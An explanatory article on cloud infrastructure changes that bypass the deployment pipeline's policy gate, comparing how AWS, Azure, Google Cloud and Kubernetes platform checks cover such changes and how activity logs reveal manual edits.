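# Infrastructure changes made outside the deployment pipeline, and the policy checks they skip

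## How a change reaches the cloud, and where the pipeline check sits

An out-of-band change is a change to cloud infrastructure that reaches the cloud provider without going through the organisation's deployment pipeline, the automated steps that put reviewed code into operation. Many organisations put a policy check in that pipeline to reject dangerous changes before they take effect. However, the provider accepts changes from anyone with valid credentials, so out-of-band changes skip the check. People make these changes in the provider's web console, with scripts, and under emergency access during outages. AI agents with credentials can make them too.

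Cloud infrastructure consists of the servers, networks, storage, firewalls and permissions that a customer rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. To get a new server, the customer sends a request, and the provider's software finds a physical host, attaches a network interface and starts the server. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines the control plane as the administrative interfaces that create, read, update, delete and list resources. The data plane is the work those resources do, such as storing a file or answering a query. An infrastructure change goes through the control-plane API (application programming interface), whether a person or a program makes it.

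### Infrastructure as code

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and permissions in text files, which a tool then uses to create or change the real resources. The most widely used tool is Terraform, made by HashiCorp. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Terraform has 62% of the market, citing Firefly, which sells tools in the same market.

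A Terraform user deals with three versions of the same infrastructure. The configuration files declare what should exist. A state file, which Terraform writes when it deploys, records the resources it manages and their attributes at the time. The third version is what actually exists at the provider. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no central list of these resources, so a program has to know about a resource before it can request its details.

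`terraform plan` lists the actions that would bring the real infrastructure into line with the configuration files. `terraform apply` carries out those actions by calling the control-plane API. A pipeline can check a change between the two commands because the plan describes it precisely before it happens.

### One change through the checked route

On AWS, the firewall rules for a production server live in a security group, a set of rules that several servers can share. SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely, usually uses port 22. An engineer who cannot log in from a hotel might open that port to 0.0.0.0/0, the range that covers every IPv4 address on the internet. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes configuration standards, recommends that no security group allow unrestricted access to remote administration ports. Turbot's *Ensure no security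 groups allow ingress from 0.0.0.0/0* reproduces this recommendation.

The change takes a few lines of Terraform. Datadog's *Security group with unrestricted access to SSH* shows an insecure block that allows TCP traffic on port 22 from 0.0.0.0/0, and a corrected block that differs only in naming two narrower address ranges. A tired reviewer could easily miss the difference, which is a fair argument for adding an automated check.

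The engineer edits the file on a branch and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the shared code. KubeDojo's *HCP Terraform Workflow Operations*, a teaching module on HashiCorp's hosted service HCP Terraform, gives the usual order of the next steps: the service computes a trial plan, checks it against policies, and estimates its cost; reviewers approve; and the service applies the change after the merge.

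The policy step is the pipeline policy gate. HCP Terraform supports two rule engines for it, HashiCorp's own Sentinel and the open-source Open Policy Agent (OPA). According to HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*, the service combines the run and plan data into one JSON file (a structured text format) and passes it to OPA. Each query returns an array, and an empty array counts as a pass. A rule for port 22 would check the security groups in the planned changes and return a violation for any that admits 0.0.0.0/0 on a port range that includes 22. Few organisations need to write this themselves, since HashiCorp's *Pre-written policy library reference* offers ready-made Sentinel policies for three versions of the CIS benchmark for AWS.

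Rules can also assess a plan as a whole. Open Policy Agent's tutorial *Terraform* assigns points to each action: 100 for deleting an autoscaling group (a pool of servers that grows and shrinks with demand), 10 for creating one and 1 for modifying one. Deleting a single server adds 10 points, and creating or modifying one adds 1. A plan passes automatically if its total is below 30 and it changes no resources that control permissions. A plan that creates one group and one server therefore passes with 11 points, while one that creates three groups and a server fails with 31.

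The effect of a failed check depends on how the organisation has configured the rule. According to HashiCorp's *Run states and stages*, failing a "hard-mandatory" Sentinel policy ends the run, and nobody can apply that plan. Failing a "soft-mandatory" Sentinel policy or a mandatory OPA policy pauses the run until someone with permission to manage overrides lets it through. If the port 22 rule is hard-mandatory, the run stops, the port stays closed, and the engineer has to find another way to log in. If the plan passes, the run waits for an authorised person to confirm it, unless the workspace applies plans automatically. The pipeline then calls the control-plane API under its own identity, the pipeline role.

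Even when a change goes through the pipeline, the policy check cannot test everything. Some values do not exist until the apply, such as an address range that Terraform has yet to compute. Open Policy Agent warns rule writers to confirm that the plan contains the information they need. The larger limitation is that the check examines a plan inside one pipeline, before one client calls the API, so it does not cover calls that reach the API another way.

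### The same change by four other routes

In the console, the engineer opens the page for the security group, adds a rule for port 22 and saves. CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs API calls, records the change. AWS publishes a sample record of a similar console edit from 2019, in which a user under the role name "Bob" opened port 998. The record lists the operation as AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress and the user agent, or client software, as the console for EC2, AWS's server-rental service. Editing a rule this way produces no plan, so the pipeline check has no input.

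An engineer can make the change with a single command. The worked example in AWS's *authorize-security-group-ingress* opens port 22 to a block of 256 addresses, and replacing that block with 0.0.0.0/0 produces the change that the gate rejected. AWS passes the new rule on to the affected servers "as quickly as possible", though there may be a small delay. The command's dry-run option only tests whether the caller has the required permissions, so an engineer with broad permissions would pass the test and could still expose the server to the whole internet.

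Scripts use the same operation. One .NET example that AWS publishes for AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress looks up the public address of the computer it is running on, then allows that computer through the firewall. Such a program can run unattended. An AI agent with direct credentials, meaning keys or sessions that work on the API without the pipeline, would typically also use a script or the command line.

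Running Terraform on a laptop is the least obvious of the four, because the engineer uses the approved tool on the approved files. HashiCorp's *Workspace settings* describes an execution mode for each workspace (the unit that holds one set of infrastructure). In remote mode, Terraform runs on HashiCorp's own virtual machines, which enables Sentinel enforcement. In local mode, it runs on the engineer's workstation, though the workspace still stores the shared state file. In *Local Execution Mode Enforcement*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user named paladin-devops had written a naming rule and tested it successfully against mock data, but a plan then ran from the command line without being flagged. The reply confirmed that Sentinel checks do not run in local mode. A command typed on a laptop can still start a remote run, where Sentinel checks apply, if the workspace is in remote mode.

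All four routes and the pipeline end in the same kind of request, a call to the provider's API. Yang and colleagues build their system on the fact that consoles, command lines, software libraries and Terraform all call these APIs, so a log of the calls captures changes from every one of them. The AWS documentation on EC2 logging likewise describes each event as a single request "from any source". In Azure, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure Resource Manager?*, one service receives the requests from every tool, then authenticates and authorises them before forwarding them.

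*Insecure AWS EC2 VPC Security Group Ingress Rule Added*, on detection.fyi, reproduces a query from the security company Elastic that searches CloudTrail for successful AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress calls opening port 22, or one of six other sensitive ports, to the whole internet. The query excludes any call whose user agent contains "Terraform" or the name of either of two similar tools, an exclusion that would have no purpose if Terraform's changes did not appear in the log as the same event. Terraform also identifies itself as Terraform when run on a laptop, so the query drops those calls along with the pipeline's. Elastic's *AWS EC2 Security Group Configuration Change* suggests the user agent as a clue to whether a change was automated or manual. It is a reasonable clue to that, but it identifies the tool and doesn't show whether the change had to pass a policy check.

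On all these routes, the provider still checks the caller's identity and permissions. It also enforces any API-level policies, which are rules applied to each request regardless of which tool sent it.

### Why engineers go round the code

Engineers rarely bypass the deployment pipeline out of recklessness. Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider about when engineers bypass infrastructure as code, and they describe the resulting changes as "valid".

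The most urgent reason to bypass the pipeline is incident response. When production is failing, an engineer wants the fix in place immediately, and tools that call the API directly, such as AWS Systems Manager Automation, are faster than a code change. For performance tuning, the reason is convenience. Finding the right scaling factor may take many trials, and each one requires writing and deploying an edit in code but only a click in the dashboard. During live debugging, engineers turn on extra logging, tracing or temporary dashboards, and Terraform offers little help with this. Even a trivial edit can be easier outside the pipeline, since adding a label to a server takes one API call, while doing it in code requires finding the module that describes the server.

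Five of the paper's seven authors work at AWS, so they had a good view of how customers behave. Still, the paper presents these as representative situations, which explain why engineers take the other routes but not how often they do.

Terraform changes the resources it manages to match its configuration files, so the next apply will overwrite an edit made outside the pipeline unless someone has copied the edit into the code. This would help if the edit had opened port 22, but if an engineer had raised a capacity limit to end an outage, a routine deployment the following week could bring the outage back.

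### Bypass is not the same as drift

Configuration drift is a difference between what the infrastructure code declares and what actually exists. People often treat it as a sign of out-of-band changes, but researchers define it differently. Yang and colleagues define drift by its cause, as the result of changes made through other interfaces. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to detect drift, defines it by the result, and lists automated scaling and inconsistencies in the provider's API as causes alongside manual fixes. *RIVA*'s broader definition is more useful here because it separates which route a change took from whether code and reality agree afterwards, and any combination of the two can occur.

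| | Code and reality differ afterwards (drift) | Code and reality agree afterwards (no drift) |
|---|---|---|
| **The change went round the pipeline (bypass)** | An engineer opens port 22 in the console, on a firewall group that Terraform manages | An engineer applies Terraform from a laptop, with code that matches the shared repository; or opens port 22 by hand and closes it an hour later |
| **Nobody went round the pipeline (no bypass)** | An autoscaler removes servers while the code still declares the old number; or the provider sets an attribute differently from the code | A pull request passes the gate, and the pipeline applies it as written |

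The laptop case leaves no mismatch to find because the state file is shared and the code matches. If the engineer applies an edit locally and merges the code the next day, the pipeline's plan contains no changes. A points score like the tutorial's, which counts creations, deletions and modifications, is then zero, so the gate may never catch the edit. A rule that reads the planned values of the whole configuration could still catch an open port, but only after the port had been open for a day.

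Edits that are later undone go missing for a different reason. When Yang and colleagues process API logs, they keep only "persistent drift", the changes that remain at the end of the log. If someone creates a resource and then deletes it, or attaches a disk and then detaches it, there is no net change to write back into the code. This filter suits their purpose, which is to bring the code and the deployed infrastructure back into agreement, but it discards evidence needed to count bypasses. For example, if someone opens a server's port 22 to the internet and closes it an hour later, the server was exposed for that hour, but the filter removes the change.

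Autoscaling commonly causes drift without bypassing the pipeline check. The autoscaling group in the OPA tutorial declares four servers, with a minimum of one and a maximum of five. If demand drops overnight and the autoscaler cuts the group to two, the code still declares four. The autoscaler made this change without its own pipeline run, but it stayed within a range that had already passed the check, so it would be odd to call the change a bypass. Provider behaviour can also cause drift without a bypass. *RIVA* describes ordinary deployments that create resources with missing or incorrect attributes and give no error message.

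A drift report may miss a change made outside the pipeline even when that change causes drift. Terraform can find changes to resources in its state file, but a new firewall group created in the console is an unmanaged resource, meaning that no code describes it, so Terraform has no record to compare it with. In *Terraform Config Drift*, a talk for HashiCorp, Bellavance says that Terraform may respond to an out-of-band change by making an update, log a difference, or miss the change entirely. Finding out how much dedicated drift detectors add would require testing those tools.

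Drift counts therefore do not measure bypass, and can be too high or too low. Heavy autoscaling can create hundreds of differences without any bypass, and engineers may apply Terraform from their laptops every day without leaving any drift to report. The number of differences also doesn't match the number of changes, since ten console edits to one firewall rule can leave a single difference and one run of a script can leave hundreds. A count of bypasses has to start from the requests and the identity behind each one, then separate the requests the pipeline role made after a gated run from the rest.

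## What the platforms check when a change skips the pipeline

The provider's permission check and any API-level policies still apply to a change that skips the pipeline. Whether they would stop an engineer from opening port 22 to the internet depends mainly on which details of the request they can check. A policy that can check only the caller and the action must either allow all of that caller's firewall edits or refuse them all. To refuse only the edit that opens the port to the internet, it must also check the port number and the address range.

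### Identity permissions

On AWS, a request comes from a user, a role or an account's root user. A role is an identity that people and programs take on for a limited session, and the root user is the login that came with the account. Administrators control users and roles with IAM (Identity and Access Management) policies, which are JSON documents that allow or deny named actions. AWS refuses a request unless a policy allows it, and a single deny overrides every allow. AWS runs this check before making the change, including when the change is a deletion. Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes (a system for running software on clusters of machines) have similar role-based systems.

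IAM policies can also set conditions. One example policy from AWS lets its holder edit the rules of any security group tagged "Department: Test". This keeps the holder from changing production groups, but the condition checks only the group's tag, not the new rule, so the holder can still open port 22 on a test server to the whole internet. AWS also notes that IAM policies don't restrict the root user.

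The engineer in the hotel probably passes this check, because an operations role usually includes permission to edit firewall rules.

### AWS service control policies and resource control policies

Companies with many AWS accounts usually join them into an organisation with one management account and multiple member accounts. A service control policy (SCP) sets the maximum permissions for users and roles in the member accounts. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, this limit applies even to the member accounts' root users and to users whom an account's administrator has given full administrative rights.

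SCPs don't apply to the management account, to callers from accounts outside the organisation, or to service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. A few tasks are also exempt, such as signing up for the Enterprise support plan as the root user.

Whether an SCP can test the address range depends on the action's condition keys, which AWS describes as the exact context available for policy decisions. For AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress, AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2* lists keys for the security group's ID, tags, region and VPC (the private network it belongs to), plus the tags on the new rule. It lists no key for the port or the address range. Global keys, which work across services, add facts such as the caller's role and IP address, but nothing about the firewall rule.

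An SCP therefore cannot deny a rule that opens access to 0.0.0.0/0 while allowing one for a single office address. It can deny AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress for everyone, for everyone except named roles, or for security groups in a particular VPC or with a particular tag. AWS's *Service control policy examples* calls SCPs "coarse-grained guardrails", which is accurate for firewall rules.

Requiring an approval tag on every new rule would not solve this problem. AWS warns that policies on the rule itself take effect only when the request includes tags, so an engineer who left them out would avoid the check.

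Other EC2 actions expose more of their content. For example, when a caller launches a fleet of servers, the condition keys include the server type and whether the disks are encrypted. An SCP can therefore refuse an unencrypted disk whichever route the request takes, and it enforces this rule as well as the pipeline does. Working out how much of a pipeline's rule set could move into SCPs requires checking each action.

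SCPs can block deletion if they list the right actions. Denying every EC2 action that begins with "Delete" would protect disks and security groups but would not block TerminateInstances, which destroys servers, or DeregisterImage, which withdraws the images that servers start from. Towards the Cloud, a site about AWS, reports that since 15 May 2026 a customer can attach ten SCPs at each level, each with up to 10,240 characters, which leaves more room for long lists than before.

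A resource control policy (RCP) sets the limit on the resource instead of the caller. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* gives the example of a storage bucket whose own policy admits users from an outside account. An RCP on the bucket's account restricts those users, but an SCP would not. RCPs don't apply to resources in the management account or to calls by service-linked roles, and they cover only some services. In July 2026 the AWS list had 25 services, including EC2 Auto Scaling but not EC2 itself. *AWS RCP Support by Service*, a page from the security vendor Native, listed 44 entries on 11 August, with the database service RDS and the code-running service Lambda still missing. Adding EC2 would not solve the port 22 problem, because RCPs are a type of IAM policy and would be limited to the same condition keys.

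AWS has a blunter setting, VPC Block Public Access, which stops traffic between the internet and a region's VPCs whatever the security groups permit. Port 22 could be open in the rules and still be unreachable from the internet. The setting would also cut off a public website, so customers create exclusions for the networks that need the internet. An SCP can limit who changes the setting or creates an exclusion, since both are EC2 actions.

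### Azure Policy

Azure Policy compares the resource that a request would produce with the organisation's rules, "without concern for who made the change", in Microsoft's words. It refuses a request that would break a rule, even if the caller has every permission. Microsoft directs customers who want to control what each user can do to Azure's role-based access control.

A rule's effect determines what happens when a request matches it. According to Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions effect basics*, Azure first runs effects that alter the request, then deny, then audit, which only records the problem. It does this before passing the request to the resource provider, the service that manages that type of resource. Deny blocks the request and returns a 403 (Forbidden) error to the caller, as Microsoft's *Azure Kubernetes Services Governance with Azure Policy* explains.

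Shukla (2024), in *Deny inbound NSG Rule creation via Azure Policy*, a post on Microsoft's community site, gives a complete definition of the port 22 rule for network security groups, Azure's counterpart to AWS security groups. The definition fits on a page. It denies a rule that allows inbound traffic if the source is "*", "Internet" or 0.0.0.0/0 and the destination port is 22, one of three other remote administration ports, or "*". Azure would refuse the change whether it came from the console, the command line, a script or Terraform on a laptop.

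As written, the definition is easy to bypass because it compares text. A rule for ports 20 to 25 includes port 22 but does not match the string "22", and two rules that each cover half the internet do not match 0.0.0.0/0. The definition also applies only to rules submitted as separate resources, so a group created with its rules already inside would need a second definition. A more careful author could fix these faults in this example, but they show that a content check at the API has to be tested as thoroughly as one in the pipeline.

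When an organisation introduces a rule against open ports, any port that is already open stays open. Azure scans existing resources once every 24 hours and reports those that break a rule, but a deny rule does nothing to them until someone sends an update to the resource.

Deletion needs a different effect, denyAction, which currently supports only DELETE. Microsoft gives an example that refuses to delete any database account with the tag "environment: prod". The protection has gaps:

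- Deleting a whole subscription removes the resources in it regardless.
- Deleting a resource group (a folder of resources) also bypasses the rule in some cases, depending on the type of resource and the policy's settings.
- Deleting a parent resource removes its children, even if denyAction protects a child from direct deletion. Microsoft's example is a storage account whose diagnostic settings disappear along with it.

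Azure never applies denyAction to policy assignments or resource locks, so that customers cannot lock themselves out. As a result, a caller with permission to remove assignments could remove the one protecting a database and then delete the database.

Administrators can exclude parts of their infrastructure from a policy or exempt a single resource. According to Microsoft, an exemption is categorized as "waiver" or "mitigated" and has an optional expiry date. Creating one requires write permission for exemptions and a separate permission on the policy assignment. Shukla warns that users with the required permissions can exempt their own resources. The Contributor role, which lets its holder manage most resources, cannot create or change policy assignments, but the Owner role has full rights over them. An engineer or script with Owner rights can therefore avoid an Azure Policy check by changing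 the policy.

### Google Cloud organisation policies

Google Cloud lets an organisation write custom constraints on the fields of a resource and enforce them across the organisation, a folder or a single project. *Manage VPC firewall rule resources by using custom constraints* lists the fields available for a firewall rule. They include the direction, protocol, ports and source ranges, which are enough to write the port 22 rule, but they do not include the caller.

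The page also gives a constraint for the port 22 case, which denies any inbound rule that allows SSH unless every source range is internal or belongs to Identity-Aware Proxy, Google's service for reaching servers without exposing them. A test command that tries to create a rule for port 22 from 0.0.0.0/0 returns "Operation denied by custom org policy", followed by the constraint's name and the administrator's explanation, so an engineer can see why the request failed.

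The example covers only the CREATE method, so an engineer could create a rule for an internal range, which the constraint allows, and then widen it to 0.0.0.0/0 with an update. Administrators can prevent this by enforcing the constraint on both CREATE and UPDATE. If a resource already violates the constraint, Google then blocks any update that doesn't fix the violation.

Neither option covers deletion, which leaves identity permissions to control it. Google's firewall rules can deny traffic as well as allow it, so deleting a deny rule can expose a port that a broader allow rule covers. No constraint would check that deletion.

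A second gap is that a constraint on Google Cloud's ordinary firewall rules does not apply to its firewall policies, which are a separate resource type with their own fields. An organisation therefore needs a constraint for each. Google Cloud's *Manage firewall policy resources by using custom constraints* covers firewall policies.

The organisation's policy administrators decide on exemptions, and can override an inherited policy for one project or make a rule depend on tags. Google Cloud says a new policy can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, and Shukla gives 5 to 15 minutes for Azure. These delays don't matter for a standing rule, but they are too long for an administrator trying to stop a script that is already running.

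### Kubernetes admission control

Kubernetes has an API server separate from the cloud provider's. Before storing a change, the server authenticates the request, checks the caller's permissions, and then runs admission control. Admission control has access to the caller's name and groups, the operation, and the full submitted object. For updates and deletions, it also has the existing object. It can therefore combine conditions that AWS and Azure check separately. For example, it can refuse a public service on port 22 unless the pipeline's account submitted it.

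ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, stable in Kubernetes since version 1.30 in 2024, evaluates short expressions inside the API server. Gatekeeper and Kyverno are separate programs that the API server calls over the network. Gatekeeper uses the same rule language as Open Policy Agent, so an organisation can reuse some of its pipeline logic, although the input has a different structure. If the API server cannot reach one of these programs, the failure policy setting determines whether it rejects or allows the request. Gatekeeper's default is to allow it, which keeps the cluster working during a fault but lets requests skip Gatekeeper's checks.

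All three can check deletions if the administrator configures them to, but Gatekeeper's default installation does not. Administrators can also exempt whole namespaces (sections of a cluster), and often do so for system components. ValidatingAdmissionPolicies cannot check changes to one another, a restriction that prevents a bad rule from locking everyone out. As a result, a caller with permission to delete one of these policies can do so without another one checking the deletion.

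Azure Policy can manage such rules centrally. Microsoft documents a Kubernetes mode for Azure Kubernetes Service clusters and clusters connected through Azure Arc. The mode's effects are audit, deny and disabled. The sample in Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions deny effect* limits which container images a cluster may run.

For port 22, the matching Kubernetes object is a Service of type LoadBalancer, which is a request for the cloud to accept outside traffic. It has a field for permitted source ranges, and in most setups leaving that field empty allows traffic from any address. An admission rule can reject a Service that exposes port 22 without a narrow range. Admission control covers every change sent to the Kubernetes API server, but an engineer who edits the security group in the AWS console changes the cloud account directly, so no admission rule runs.

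### CloudFormation Hooks and Control Tower proactive controls

AWS can check the full content of a firewall rule, but only when the change is made in certain ways. One is through CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, which can run a check called a Hook before it creates, updates or deletes a resource. The Hook receives the resource's proposed configuration, including its ports and address ranges, and can stop the operation or issue a warning. A Hook that rejects rules opening port 22 to 0.0.0.0/0 is simple to write.

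Hooks also work with Cloud Control API, a uniform AWS interface for managing many types of resource. Terraform connects to a platform through a plug-in called a provider, and there are two for AWS. The AWSCC provider uses Cloud Control API, so an organisation can apply Hooks to it. The ordinary AWS provider, which most Terraform code uses, calls each service's API directly. Hooks do not run on those calls, except where the Terraform code declares a CloudFormation stack.

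Control Tower, AWS's service for governing many accounts, offers "proactive controls", which are ready-made Hooks that check resources in CloudFormation deployments. A company that deploys with the ordinary Terraform provider could turn on every proactive control and none would check its firewall rules, whether a change came from the pipeline, a laptop or the console. Control Tower also offers preventive controls, built on SCPs and RCPs, which apply however a change is made.

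### Closing the gap by checking content at the API

An organisation can copy the gate's rules into the platform so that they also apply to changes made outside the pipeline. On Azure and Google Cloud this works well for rules about a single resource, such as those on open ports, permitted regions or required tags. On AWS it works only where the action has a suitable condition key.

Enforcing a rule in both the pipeline and the platform means maintaining it twice, typically in two languages. A port 22 rule might exist in Sentinel for the pipeline and in JSON for Azure, and the two can diverge unnoticed until a plan passes the pipeline check and then fails during the apply. The pipeline copy is still worth keeping because engineers learn during review whether the rule allows a change, instead of partway through the deployment.

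The API copy has the advantage of running on the actual request, so Azure or Google can test an address range that was still unknown when the gate checked the plan.

A new rule can also break automation that people have forgotten about. Microsoft recommends starting with an audit effect because an enforcement effect might interfere with, for example, an existing script that scales an application. Google has a dry-run mode for the same purpose.

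### Closing the gap by refusing every identity except the pipeline

Alternatively, the platform can test who is making a change rather than what the change contains. If it refuses changes from every identity except the pipeline role, engineers have to send changes through the pipeline, where the gate can apply any rule. This suits AWS, because SCPs are good at testing the caller but poor at testing the content of a firewall rule. The SCP below allows only the pipeline role to change inbound firewall rules.

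```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "FirewallEditsOnlyFromPipeline",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "ec2:AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress",
      "ec2:ModifySecurityGroupRules"
    ],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "ArnNotLike": {
        "aws:PrincipalArn": [
          "arn:aws:iam::*:role/pipeline-deploy",
          "arn:aws:iam::*:role/emergency-admin"
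        ]
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The policy denies two actions, adding an inbound rule and modifying an existing rule, unless the caller is using the pipeline-deploy role or the emergency-admin role, which is for break-glass access. An engineer using neither role who tries to open port 22 in the console gets an "access denied" error, and would get the same error for a harmless rule. RevokeSecurityGroupIngress was deliberately left off the deny list so that anyone with ordinary permission can still close a port in a hurry, although this also means they can cut off a service by mistake.

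Even this small policy breaks several things:

- The console's wizard for launching a server normally offers to create a security group with SSH open, and that step fails.
- Scripts that add their own computer's address to the firewall stop working, as do Systems Manager automations that edit firewall rules, unless they run under one of the two roles.
- CloudFormation deployments that touch firewall rules fail too, unless they use a permitted role.
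- A Kubernetes cluster on AWS often runs a controller that opens firewall rules for new load balancers under its own role. New services in that cluster stay unreachable until someone adds the role to the exceptions.

Every role on the SCP's exemption list can change infrastructure without going through the pipeline's policy checks. Service-linked roles do not need to be listed because SCPs do not affect them, so ordinary autoscaling continues to work.

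Extending the pattern from firewall rules to all changes is harder. The EC2 reference lists rebooting a server and taking a disk snapshot under the same "Write" label as creating a network, so an SCP that denied every write would stop the on-call engineer from restarting a stuck server. Policies also cannot refer to the label, so the author has to list actions by name or wildcard and update the list as AWS adds new ones. For storage and database services, many writes are part of the application's normal operation, and denying them would take the application down.

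The example also has gaps. Someone could attach an existing, more open security group to the server, or widen a shared address list that a rule refers to, since both are separate actions that the policy doesn't deny. The asterisk in place of the account number matches a role with the right name in any member account, so anyone with permission to create roles could create a new "pipeline-deploy" role and use it. A production version would add a statement that denies changes to these roles, including to the list of who may assume them. Like all SCPs, neither version has any effect in the management account.

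The pattern also requires that only the pipeline use the pipeline role. AWS can confirm that a request came from pipeline-deploy, but not that a gate approved it. If engineers can assume the role from a laptop, or if a second pipeline uses it without a gate, the SCP allows their changes. The pattern also makes the deployment service a single point of failure, because when the service is down, the emergency role is the only way to change a firewall rule.

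Organisations can use built-in platform features for some of this. AWS (2024) announced that Control Tower's configurable preventive controls accept exemptions for named callers and resources, which gives the same general denial with listed exceptions. On Azure, the simplest version is to grant write roles only to the pipeline's identity and give people read access. Google Cloud's IAM deny policies accept a list of exempt callers, and a Kubernetes admission policy can check the username directly.

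### Pipeline rules that cannot move to the API

Some rules depend on information that no single request contains. For example, the policy in the Open Policy Agent tutorial scores a whole plan, and a plan that creates three autoscaling groups and a server fails with 31 points. The API receives the same plan as separate requests that each create one resource. Each request would score 10 points or fewer, and an API-level policy keeps no running total. A limit on how much one deployment may delete has the same problem. The platform can refuse deletions by caller or by tag, but not by how many came before.

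Rules about combinations of resources, such as a requirement that every new database have a backup schedule, are also difficult to check at the API. A plan includes both the database and its schedule, but at the API the database usually has to exist first, so a strict check would refuse every database. Azure partly addresses this with two effects that run after the resource provider reports success. One records that the related resource is missing, and the other deploys it. This is probably good enough for a missing backup schedule, but it comes too late for a rule meant to prevent exposure.

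The provider can't check rules about the deployment process, because the pipeline never sends it the run's cost estimate, the number of reviewers, or the module and branch the code came from. An organisation that needs these rules to hold for every change has to force changes through the pipeline with a caller restriction like the SCP above.

The table sets out which routes each check covers and what becomes of the port 22 request.

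| Platform | Check | Routes it covers | What it can test | Port 22 open to 0.0.0.0/0 | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Pipeline policy gate | Pipeline only | The whole plan | Refused in the pipeline, missed elsewhere | Yes |
| AWS | IAM permissions | All | Caller, action, some properties | Refused only if the caller may not edit that group's rules at all | Yes |
| AWS | Service control policy | All, in member accounts | Caller, action, some properties | As for IAM permissions | Yes |
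| AWS | Resource control policy | All, for supported services | Caller, action, some properties | No effect (EC2 not on the July 2026 list) | Yes, for supported services |
| AWS | CloudFormation Hooks | CloudFormation and Cloud Control API, including Terraform's AWSCC provider | Full proposed configuration | Refused on those routes; missed for the console, direct API calls and Terraform's ordinary AWS provider | Yes |
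| AWS | Control Tower proactive controls | CloudFormation | Full proposed configuration | Refused in CloudFormation, missed elsewhere | Not their purpose |
| Azure | Azure Policy, deny | All | Resulting resource, whoever the caller is | Refused | No |
| Azure | Azure Policy, denyAction | All | Resource to be deleted | Does not apply | Yes, with gaps for parent resources, resource groups and subscriptions |
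| Google Cloud | Custom constraint | All | Resource fields, whoever the caller is | Refused, if the constraint covers updates as well as creation | No |
| Kubernetes | Admission control | All requests to the cluster's API server | Caller, action, full object | Refused for a Service in the cluster, missed for an edit to the cloud firewall | Yes, if the administrator includes it |

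## What cloud activity logs show about manual changes

How much the gaps in these checks matter depends on how often changes skip the pipeline. Activity logs are the most direct evidence, because they record changes made by every route in the same format and identify the caller. The main published figure comes from Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software. It found that at least 38% of the AWS customers in its data had recently made changes by hand in the console. This is a share of organisations, and nobody appears to have published the share of cloud changes that skip the pipeline, which would take more work to extract from the same logs.

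### Datadog's count of organisations

For the April 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of DevSecOps*, the company searched CloudTrail logs for nine types of event that someone had triggered by hand in the AWS console within a 14-day window:

- RunInstances and CreateInstances, which start servers
- AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress, which adds an inbound firewall rule
- CreateVpc, which creates a private network
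- CreateDBInstance and CreateDBCluster, which create databases
- CreateCluster, which creates a cluster, for example to run containers
- CreateKeyPair, which creates a key for logging in to servers
- RegisterTaskDefinition, which registers the settings for a container workload

All nine create or add something, so deleting a database, resizing a server or editing a permissions policy in the console would not have counted.

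Datadog counted an organisation if every AWS account it monitored with Datadog had at least one of the nine events. Datadog assumed that each customer monitors at least one production account, so a customer with console changes in all its monitored accounts must have made one in production.

This method is reasonable when production accounts can't be identified, but it treats large and small customers differently. A company with 20 accounts whose engineers edit production by hand every day would not count if any other account had no manual changes that fortnight, while a company with one account would count after launching a single server by hand. If the assumption about production holds, 38% is a minimum, as Datadog's "at least" implies. A customer that monitors only test accounts would be counted wrongly, though most paying customers presumably want to monitor production.

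One event per account is enough for an organisation to be counted, so the figure shows how widespread console changes are but not how many there are. Datadog's (2024) press release described these organisations as relying on manual operations "instead of automation", which the data can't show. An organisation that launched one server by hand in its only account, and ran 500 pipeline deployments in the same fortnight, would be among the 38%.

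Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2025) again reports at least 38%, using the same nine events and the same rule about accounts. It also found that 80% of organisations on AWS used at least one infrastructure-as-code tool, up from 71% in the 2024 edition. The matching 38% doesn't prove that console use held steady, because the 2024 figure covers 14 days, while the 2025 edition gives its data window as March 2025. A longer window gives each account more time to record an event.

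Datadog reports that some organisations use both infrastructure code and the console, but doesn't say how many. If the 80% using infrastructure code and the 38% using the console are drawn from the same set of organisations, at least 18% must do both, because the two figures add up to 118%. The rest of the 38% could be organisations with no infrastructure code, where a console edit has no pipeline to bypass.

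Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026), published in February, no longer includes a measure of console changes, so the latest figure is still for March 2025. The report's five findings cover vulnerable and outdated libraries, newly released software, GitHub Actions and the ranking of vulnerabilities.

### How a log entry reveals a manual change

To pick out the manual events, Datadog used a method from the security blogger Arkadiy Tetelman, who has published two versions of it.

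*Detecting Manual AWS Console Actions* (Tetelman, 2019) describes an alert that the author's organisation used instead of banning manual changes. All its engineers had full access to the console, and the alert fired whenever one of them changed something there, such as a firewall rule. CloudTrail had no field that marked an event as coming from the console, so the alert relied on the user agent. It matched "console.amazonaws.com", anything beginning with "S3Console/" or "Mozilla/" (which is how web browsers identify themselves), and several less obvious strings. It then discarded some calls by AWS's own services, along with events whose names began with Get, Describe, List or Head, which it treated as read-only.

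He had to tune the list by trial and error because the dashboards for different AWS services used different user agents, and some passed on the browser's own.

Five years later, Tetelman called this approach "misguided" in *Detecting Manual AWS Actions*. A hand-made list would never cover every user agent the console produces, or keep up with new ones. The approach also looked only for console changes, while he wanted to find all manual changes by employees, including those made from the command line.

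The 2024 version checks who made the call. At Tetelman's employer, staff can reach AWS only through Okta, a single sign-on service. Okta sets the session name, which appears in that session's log entries, to the employee's email address. The alert fires on any event where the session name ends in the company's domain and CloudTrail's readOnly field is false. AWS labels some harmless reads as changes, so he keeps a long list of exclusions. The list also contains real changes too routine for an alert, such as uploading or deleting stored files.

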